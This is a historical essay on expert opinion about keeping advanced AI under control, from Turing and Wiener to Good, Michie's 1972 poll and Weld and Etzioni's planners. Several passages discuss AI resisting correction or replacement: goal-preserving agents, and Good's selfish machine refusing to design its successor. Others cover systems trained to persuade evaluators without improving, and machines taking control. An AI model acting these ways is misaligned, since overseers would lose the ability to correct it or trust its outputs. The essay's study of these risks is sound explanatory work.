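# What AI researchers have thought about keeping advanced AI under control, from 1950 to 2026

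## What the question is and how expert opinion is measured

Since about 1950, people working on artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about whether humans can keep control of very capable machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, traces the worry about losing control to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Most researchers who spoke on the matter seem to have expected careful programming to keep advanced machines within the limits their makers set, but a minority in the field warned that it would not.

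It is hard to establish how large each camp was. Hardly anyone surveyed large numbers of researchers on the question before about 2012, so a claim about what "most" of them thought in 1965 or 1985 rests on those who happened to publish, sit on a panel or answer a small poll. The later evidence is richer but easy to misread.

### Three claims about control

People who argue about control often defend different claims. The obedience claim is that a machine does only what its programmers told it to do. The design claim is that careful design can keep an advanced machine within bounds. The containment claim is that people can confine or switch off a machine that goes out of bounds.

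Suppose Anna and Ben each set their mail program to answer every incoming message with a note that they are away, which looks harmless to both of them. Anna sends Ben one last message before she leaves. Ben's program answers it, Anna's program answers the answer, and by morning each of them has thousands of messages. The programs caused this flood by following their instructions exactly, so someone can fully accept the obedience claim and still reject the design claim.

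A defender of the design claim can fairly reply that the program needs a rule never to answer automatic messages. A lot of software becomes reliable because people fix it after it fails. But this fix comes after the flood of messages, and it is possible only because somebody can still log in and turn the replies off. So confidence in design often depends on the containment claim without anyone saying so. Whether fixing failures afterward also works for much more capable machines depends on whether the first serious failure leaves people able to make the fix.

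The obedience claim is also weaker than it was. Older programs followed rules that people wrote, but most current AI models learn from data. Developers write the learning procedure and choose the data, and training produces the behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The computer had executed its code correctly, yet no programmer had told it to prefer that spot. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The holiday reply is closer to goal misspecification, in which the goal people specify is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In another experiment in the report, feedback on answers made AI systems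 better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers did not improve.

According to the review, a severe loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The design claim is mostly about propensity, while the containment claim depends on the capability and the setting, which people partly choose. For example, a system with access to cloud computing might create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot lacks the access to do so.

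Two researchers can give the same low estimate of the danger for unrelated reasons. Some sceptics in the review argue that AI systems will never develop the capabilities that would make them dangerous, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. New evidence about capabilities should change the first group's estimates but might not change the second group's.

### The terms, and where their definitions differ

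Control is the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to direct, correct and stop it. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers intend. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. Either perfect alignment or perfect containment would be enough to prevent most harm, but researchers expect neither to be perfect and disagree about how much to rely on each.

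Published definitions of loss of control differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several and concludes that they cover similar ground but vary too much to yield a common definition. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that its developer cannot reliably shut down would seem to meet this definition. A statement that experts signed at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai has a much higher threshold, requiring "catastrophic and existential risks".

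Publications also differ in how they treat cases in which people passively cede control to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts these as loss of control, along with cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the active kind. If an economy handed one decision after another to software until no person could take them back, that would count as loss of control under the Singapore Consensus definition but fall largely outside the chapter's discussion.

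Chin, Chiodo and colleagues make the most radical proposal in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They complain that the literature rarely defines control before discussing its loss, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can be in control without commanding an AI system, as long as they still get the food, shelter and company they want. They can also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses can therefore come from AI far below superintelligence, meaning machines that would far outdo the best humans, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. This may be a good way to think about what people value, but it widens the question so much that a researcher who says loss of control is likely in this sense has not agreed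 with the dissenters of the 1960s.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though surveys define it differently and some use a much more demanding definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Because people could survive such a loss, someone can consistently give 10 per cent to an existential catastrophe and 2 per cent to extinction. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

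The main argument linking capability to danger is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a capable system the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. If this is true, a system could resist its makers even if no one gave it a hostile goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form, and philosophers have since tested it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few of them rationally set out to become billionaires, because the attempt demands too much and usually fails. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first. Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with desires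 drawn at random from all possible desires and works out which choices decision theory would favour. The result is a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep more options open later, and choices that preserve the agent's existing desires, but no general bias towards survival or resources.

Gallow concludes that this gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. The last of those tilts, toward preserving present goals, is still a concern for the narrower question of control, because developers will find such a system hard to correct. Gallow also grants only for the sake of argument that goals are random. Developers train systems for particular tasks, which could make the real distribution of goals either safer or more dangerous.

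### Who counts as an expert

People who study what "AI experts" think have usually asked one of four groups: researchers who publish at leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, elected fellows of a learned society, staff at the laboratories that build the largest models, and specialists in AI safety.

Conference authors are numerous and easy to list, so they are the natural choice for a large survey. However, many of them work on narrow technical problems and may never have thought about loss of control before being surveyed. Fellows have long and distinguished records, often in methods that newer ones have replaced. Laboratory staff see new systems first, but their income depends on the company, which could tempt them to play down the danger or play up the product's power. Safety specialists know the arguments best, but people who find the danger negligible are unlikely to make a career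 of studying it, so specialists are in the group partly because they are concerned.

The choice of whom to survey can reverse the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of conference authors and three quarters of safety specialists think loss of control is likely. A survey of 80 authors and 20 specialists would find 35 people out of 100 who think so. A survey of 20 authors and 80 specialists would find 65, even though opinion within each group is the same. Each side has some grounds to object to the other's sample, since the conference authors have not studied the question and the specialists chose to study it because they were already worried. I know of no neutral group that would settle this, so any figure should be reported with a description of the people surveyed.

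### What each kind of evidence can show

Published statements make up nearly all of the record for the first sixty years. An essay or lecture documents a named person's view, its date and the reasons for it better than any questionnaire, but it does not show how many colleagues agreed. Silence is also hard to interpret. A researcher who never wrote about loss of control may have thought the idea absurd or too remote to bother with, or may have thought that discussing it would hurt funding.

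Panels bring people together to produce an agreed text. Seventy-five experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the report carries a disclaimer that its text should not be taken as the view of any particular individual. Such a document is useful for finding where experts agree and disagree, but not for counting how many hold each view, because "some experts" could mean five people or fifty.

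Interviews are better at bringing out reasons. The interviewer can check that the person understood the question and follow up on a strange answer, but samples are small and a leading question can badly distort the answers.

An open letter shows the minimum number of people who were willing to endorse a statement publicly. It does not show what share of researchers agree with the statement, because some of those who did not sign disagreed, some disliked one phrase, and some never saw the letter. The signatories may agree with one another only on the few lines they signed.

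Only surveys can estimate what share of a group holds a view, and their estimates are reliable only when researchers define the group in advance and enough of its members reply.

### Who answers, and what the wording does

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer a survey. Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who do not. A low response rate makes a large bias possible but does not prove there is one.

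Suppose that researchers invite 1,000 people to a survey, 150 reply, and 60 of those, or 40 per cent, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The true share among everyone invited could be as low as 6 per cent, if all 850 people who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, or as high as 91 per cent, if they would all have given 10 per cent or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but a milder difference in who replies still changes the result. If worried people, meaning those who would answer 10 per cent or more, are twice as likely to reply as the rest, then the 1,000 include 250 worried people, of whom 60 replied, and 750 others, of whom 90 replied. The true share is then 25 per cent. If the others are twice as likely to reply, it is about 57 per cent.

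Nonresponse could bias a survey in either direction. Researchers who are worried about AI may welcome a chance to say so, while those who find the question silly may ignore the invitation. But worried researchers may also be too busy to respond. A larger sample does not help if the same kind of person keeps declining. It does help to have some independent information about the people who did not respond, such as their seniority, their field or their answers to a short follow-up.

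Framing effects can also distort survey results. These are changes in answers caused by wording that should make no difference. For example, survey designers might ask for the year by which AGI is as likely as not, or for the chance of AGI by 2050. A person who answers "2050" to the first question should answer "50 per cent" to the second. Designers can test for a framing effect by giving each version to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If the halves disagree by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference, and neither figure should be treated as the group's settled belief.

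Some differences in wording ought to change the answer, and these are not framing effects. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes, so a consistent person cannot give it a lower probability than extinction. The answer also depends on whether the question assumes that AGI arrives. If someone sees a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does, they put the chance of catastrophe from AGI this century at 10 per cent, but a newspaper could report either 20 or 10 per cent.

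### One set of answers, three headlines

Even with a perfect sample and a clear question, someone still has to summarise the answers. Suppose five researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 70 per cent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 5 per cent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 86 divided by 5, or 17.2 per cent. The share at or above a threshold is the proportion of people whose answer was at least that high. Two of the five people, or 40 per cent, answered at least 10 per cent.

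| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 per cent | Typical researcher sees a 1-in-20 risk |
| Mean | 17.2 per cent | Researchers put the average risk at 17 per cent |
| Share answering at least 10 per cent | 2 of 5 | Four in ten researchers see at least a 1-in-10 risk |

All three headlines are accurate, but a reader could easily think they came from three different surveys. The median is the middle answer, regardless of how extreme the others are. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which suits a decision about a rare but enormous loss, but one person's answer can change it a lot. If the researcher who answered 70 had answered 20, the mean would fall to 7.2, while the median and the share would stay the same. The share depends on the chosen cutoff. If the researcher who answered 10 had answered 9, the mean would fall only to 17 and the median would stay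 the same, but the share would drop from "four in ten" to "two in ten".

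## 1950 to 1973: Wiener, Samuel and the first poll

The obedience claim is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark was about originality, but later writers used it to reassure people that they would keep control of machines, since a machine can do only what people order it to do.

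### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory of computing, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing (1950) accepted that the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to believe the Engine could learn. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can learn, the Engine could have too, so her remark sets no limit on machines in general.

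Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. This is a weak reply, because those surprises came mostly from his own mistakes. His better reply was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every rule in a program and still not know what it will do. Watching the program run may not help much either. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones.

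Turing's discussion of learning has the most to do with control. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He had tried this on one machine but did not consider the experiment a real success. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

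Turing explained that a computer can follow fixed rules and still learn, because the rules for learning stay the same while learning changes other, more temporary rules. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. So a machine can follow its programmer's instructions exactly and still behave in ways that nobody wrote down. This undermines the obedience claim, but it does not show that a learning machine would be hard to control. Most schoolteachers, for example, keep order despite knowing very little about what happens in their pupils' brains.

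Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme on which a panel debated what each guest said. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

In another broadcast that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) considered the containment claim. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his suggestion that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing said that even if this worked, people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species, but he did not say that it would fail. In both talks he went from greater intelligence to a threat to human control and left out most of the steps between them.

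### How Samuel's checkers program learned

By the end of the 1950s, people could argue about a real learning machine. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program searched for moves and how it learned.

The program used a procedure called minimax. It looked some moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and chose its move on the assumption that its opponent would always make the reply that led to the lowest score. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +6 or −4, and the replies to move B lead to +2 or +1. The opponent would pick −4 after A and +1 after B, so the program plays B, even though A could have led to the best position.

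The program calculated each score from weighted features of the board, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. If a one-piece lead has a weight of 5 and each extra available move a weight of 1, a position with one more piece and two fewer moves than the opponent scores 5 − 2 = 3. Changing the weights can change the score, and therefore the move the program chooses.

Such a program could learn in two ways. It could store positions along with the scores it had already worked out for them, so that later searches could use them, or it could change the weights. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the second method in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article for *Science*. In his account,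 the machine stops playing from time to time, goes through the record of past games, and works out which weights best fit the games that were won. It then plays on with those weights.

People therefore chose the features and the learning procedure, and the program learned the weights by playing. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing off a won game, because most of them used the same strategy throughout. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) put Samuel's program at the level of a good county player, far above Samuel himself. In 1962 the program won a single game in a publicised match against Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the win was exaggerated until people wrongly believed that checkers was a solved game.

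### Wiener's argument

Wiener had given his article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He began by completely rejecting a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so people can always step in and change what it does. He gave several reasons.

Wiener started with the checkers machines. He wrote that because they learned to beat their programmers with tactics nobody had foreseen, they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". This is overstated. Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves, but that is a much smaller loss than being unable to stop it. He could still stop the program whenever he liked, erase the weights and start again.

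Wiener's next argument, about speed, is much stronger, and it doesn't require machines to be smarter than people. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car. If a program sends out 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press the off switch, 10,000 wrong orders will go out even if the switch works perfectly.

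Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disease in which a patient's muscles may be healthy but he cannot stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have the power to turn a machine off but not the information to know when to do it. This is a direct reply to the containment claim, including Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments, because someone has to recognise those moments.

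Wiener then warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave two examples in which a request is granted exactly as stated. In the first, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second is "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father uses a magic talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

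Wiener's military example shows the danger better than the bottle factory, whose owner had six months to look in the warehouse. He thought that learning machines might well come to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine could win by those rules and destroy the country, and nobody could correct the rules afterwards.

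The two arguments depend on each other. Wiener warned about a machine that has a slightly wrong purpose and works too fast for anyone to interrupt in time. If it worked slowly, someone would probably notice the wrong purpose and stop it, and if its purpose were right, there might be no need to stop it.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves, an argument that holds up less well. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Many a clever Greek slave, he said, must have ended up running his Roman master's affairs. But the Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no comparable reason to think a machine would want anything beyond what its makers had given it.

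### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has extracts containing his main points. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

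Samuel's criticism was fair, because Wiener had written about genies, one of which had vowed to kill the man who freed it, and about slaves who dominated their masters. Popular fears were similar. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature in *Fortune*, with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. Samuel's point that a computer has no will was a useful correction for readers who pictured one that resented its owner.

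The choice between magic and mechanical people is less persuasive. Turing would not have objected to the idea that people are mechanical. He had compared studying the mind to peeling an onion, with each mechanical function a skin to strip off, and he thought nothing might be left at the end. In any case, Wiener's bottle factory example does not depend on magic or on a theory of the human will.

Samuel's points about will and intention don't refute the argument about speed, because a machine without a will can still finish its work before anyone notices that something is wrong.

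Samuel's own account supports Wiener's point about wrongly stated purposes. In the bottle factory example, the programmer intends to make as many bottles as possible, and the machine derives subsidiary intentions from this, such as ordering more glass, running at night and filling every available shed. Each of them follows from the programmer's instructions by the programmer's rules, as Samuel said, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel was probably right that the machine's intentions came from the programmer, but that does not show that the programmer stated the purpose correctly.

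The phrase "put in" also has two meanings. Samuel put a learning procedure into his program, and the weights followed from that procedure and the games played, so in one sense he put the weights in too. In another sense he didn't, because he couldn't have told anyone what they would be. Turing had already described the mistake of treating these two senses as the same when he wrote that people confuse knowing a fact with knowing its consequences. Michie credited Samuel's own program with helping to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", which is nearly word for word what Samuel had written in *Science*.

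Samuel could have replied with the usual defence of the design claim, that programmers fix errors once they show up. That answer is enough for checkers, where bad weights only lose someone a game, but Wiener was worried about mistakes that nobody could undo. So beneath their argument about will, the two men disagreed about whether future machines' mistakes would be small and slow enough to correct. Neither had much evidence about that in 1960. More than half a century later, the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a more developed case for trusting design when he argued for building limits into the machines themselves.

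Samuel did not change his mind. Two years after the exchange, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an older paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981) wrote in his draft that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified".

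The same comments show that Wiener had once been much closer to Samuel's view. In the older paper, which Samuel dated to 1952, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel attributed this calm to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far inferior to the brain. By 1981 Samuel thought computers had overcome much of this inferiority, but he still accepted Wiener's earlier conclusion.

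Twenty years without a disaster shows that the automation of the 1960s and 1970s was manageable. But Wiener had said that the danger would grow as machines became more capable, and he had expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. The good record of much weaker machines is little evidence for or against that prediction.

### Good's docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, thought about much more capable machines than Wiener did. In his 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that this would set off an "explosion" of progress. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

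Three years later, Good (1962) was concerned about conflict between machines and proposed that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better machine to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This avoids the refusal but leaves people with a more powerful selfish machine.

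Good's best-known argument is in a paper usually dated 1965, though its volume is dated 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

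Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and each machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better. After ten generations the score is about 5,800. Now suppose that improvements get harder to find, so that the first gain is 50 points and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the score never reaches 200. In 1950 Turing had similarly asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above critical size, in which each disturbance sets off more than one other. Good assumed that machine design would be like such a pile, but his definition doesn't prove it.

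The problem with Good's proviso about docility is that it makes a good outcome depend on the machine being docile without saying how to make it so. Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it. But people would have reason to trust the explanation only if the machine was already docile, and in that case they would already have much of the control they were asking about. If it wasn't docile, its advice could be wrong or deliberately misleading.

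People often quote Good's conclusion without the proviso. Gizmodo points out that they also tend to leave out his opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good saw the danger that worried Wiener but still wanted people to build the machine soon, so he was not simply warning against advanced machines. He also thought his colleagues were neglecting the problem of control, and he found it "curious" that people outside science fiction so seldom raised it.

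### The poll of 1972

The articles by Samuel, Wiener and Good don't show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, can't be placed on either side because no remark of his about control from these years can be traced with enough confidence.

The only count of researchers' views from this period is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported it in *Nature* in February 1973. One question, which Michie paraphrased rather than quoted, was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who replied to it, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

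In the only poll from this period, about as many respondents saw a real risk of takeover as dismissed it, which would surprise someone who had read only Samuel. Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life, so they weren't simply pessimists about technology.

The respondents were roughly divided between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of these forecasts had not yet turned out wrong. So the poll doesn't support the idea that only people who expected intelligent machines very soon took the risk seriously.

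The figures are rough, however, even for the people polled. Michie did not say how many of the 67 answered the takeover question. If 40 did, and 20 of them chose "negligible", the share of all 67 who found the risk negligible could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on what the other 27 thought. Even if all 67 answered and were a random sample of the field, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

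There is no sign that the poll's respondents were chosen at random. AI Impacts notes that Michie said almost nothing about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. If the organisers mostly asked people they knew, the results could reflect the opinions of a single social circle.

The answers are also hard to interpret. "Negligible" and "substantial" are so vague that a researcher who put the risk at 3 per cent could reasonably have chosen either. "Ultimate" sets no deadline, so someone who expected trouble in three hundred years could have answered "substantial" and felt no urgency. The answers to the takeover question also don't show people's reasons. Some of those who answered "negligible" may have trusted programmers, as Samuel did, while others may have doubted that such machines would exist.

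Still, the poll makes it hard to say confidently that nearly everyone in the field agreed with Samuel. Researchers who worried about the danger may mostly have kept quiet, while those who dismissed it published their views. A meeting in June 1972 offers some evidence for this. Ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries, including Michie, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from intelligent machines.

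Michie reported the group's concern that computer networks might one day run a city's telephones, electricity, police and banks, and that its residents could come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control any longer. This concern is closer to the gradual ceding of control described in the Singapore Consensus than to a machine seizing power. The group suggested auditing programs, developing software that could analyse other software, and using programs to teach people about the systems they relied on.

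But they put off acting on the risks, saying that 1972 was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that this claim was disingenuous and that they made it partly because of threats to their funding. Some of them may have sincerely believed it, since most of their colleagues in the poll thought that human-level machines were decades away. But if fear for their funding kept researchers from speaking up, there were more dissenters in these years than the published record shows.

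## 1974 to 2009: rules written into programs, and those who thought they would fail

The men who met on Lake Como in 1972 feared that a city might one day depend on programs nobody could understand. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that governments and armies already depended on such programs. He had become famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described large programs that changing teams had patched for years, until nobody left could explain their results, and said that people in power acted on those results anyway. Wiener had warned that human criticism of a machine may come too late to matter, and Weizenbaum thought this had already happened.

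Weizenbaum thought people were handing decisions over to computers, and that responsibility disappeared in the process. He did not expect machines to seize power. Suppose a benefits office uses a program with 300,000 lines of code, and the program rejects a family's claim. The clerk says the computer decided, the programmers say they only followed the rules, and the officials who wrote the rules say they never meant to exclude such a family. If nobody can find out what went wrong and correct it, the office has already lost part of its control over the program, even though it could switch the computer off that afternoon.

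Weizenbaum also thought that people should keep some tasks however well computers performed them. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) described the book as being about the immorality of giving computers such tasks. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to the book, explains that Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that someone could program, from choosing, which requires judgement.

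John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, wrote a scathing review in which he read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and pointed to a passage in which he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. He thought that a computer's intelligence must always be alien in some human affairs, because it learns from different experiences than a person does. He therefore opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it seemed to work, comparing it to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" certain disorders but also harms the patient.

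McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, countered that people who are deaf, mute and blind also have very different experiences, yet develop a surprisingly similar view of the world. He added that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he would criticise the assumptions, not rationality. That is good advice for a short program whose assumptions anyone can read, but Weizenbaum was worried about programs whose assumptions nobody could find any more, and McCarthy's reply did not address those.

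Ten years later the two men were still arguing. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) granted that someone might one day put too much trust in an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. He expected this mistake to be "rudely corrected", like other errors of overconfidence. He wrote that overconfidence in programs had so far done less harm than overconfidence in the seals of rocket boosters. A failed seal had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger four months earlier.

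By then a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, was already injuring patients. In a 1993 investigation, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner counted six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, five of them before McCarthy wrote. The manufacturer had relied on software to do what safety hardware had done in earlier models, and at first it told hospitals that the machine could not have given an overdose. McCarthy could hardly have known about this. He was right in the sense that people eventually found and fixed the faults, but this took more than a year and a half, even though one person had written the program.

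### A planner that can refuse an order

McCarthy was relying on people to correct mistakes after they happened, but Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington wanted programs to avoid them. Their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, had just discussed what the laws implied for information technology. Weld and Etzioni's paper gives the clearest technical version of the design claim, which most researchers who wrote on the matter seem to have accepted.

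Their version of the design claim conflicts with the obedience claim. They wrote that an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts by itself to reach a goal, "should not slavishly obey human commands". In one of their examples, a robot ordered to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a user tells a software agent to get disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

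Both agents could be using a planning program. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions, each with the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that follow. It can then work backwards from the goal. If the goal is a printout of a compressed file, the planner searches for an action that produces printouts and finds "print". But "print" needs an uncompressed file, so the planner puts "uncompress" before it. The plan is now complete, and the agent will leave the file uncompressed because the goal didn't include compressing it again.

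Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of condition. The first, "dont-disturb", protects things that the agent must never damage. Call the state of the world at the start W0 and the state after step j of the plan Wj. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and everything that C applies to,

if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wj.

The agent must therefore avoid causing new violations but need not repair old ones. If C requires that nobody else can read a certain user's files, the agent must not expose any of them, but it can ignore a file that was already exposed. A person can give the agent any number of dont-disturb conditions and they will never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

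In the paper's example, the condition is that every file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. The user asks the agent to reduce disk use, and the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds the deletion to the plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition. The file isn't on tape, so deleting it from the disk would break the condition. The planner then has four possible repairs.

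| Repair | When it works | For paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, because the file was on the disk |
| Confront | The effect happens only in certain circumstances, which the planner can prevent | No, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the condition in another way | Yes, by copying the file to tape first |
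| Refuse | The planner can always drop the action and look for another | Yes, by finding another way to free space |

The agent either archives the paper and then deletes it, or leaves it alone. If every way of freeing space would destroy an unarchived file, it disobeys the user. The check takes little computation. The number of comparisons grows with the number of effects times the length of the condition, so an action with five effects and a condition with two parts needs roughly ten.

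The other condition, "restore", is for things that the agent may disturb as long as it puts them back as they were. If users want their compressed files to stay compressed, the planner first finds a plan for printing a file and then adds a step that compresses it again. If the agent can't both carry out the user's order and clean up, it carries out the order and leaves the mess. It can also leave a mess unnecessarily, because it chooses how to reach the goal before it considers how to clean up, and may choose a method that it can't clean up after.

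All this assumes that the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has exactly the effects on its list. These are strong assumptions, and Weld and Etzioni stated most of them. If the tape drive is jammed, for example, the agent would send the copy command, record in its model that paper.tex is now on tape, and delete the only copy while satisfying every condition it knows about.

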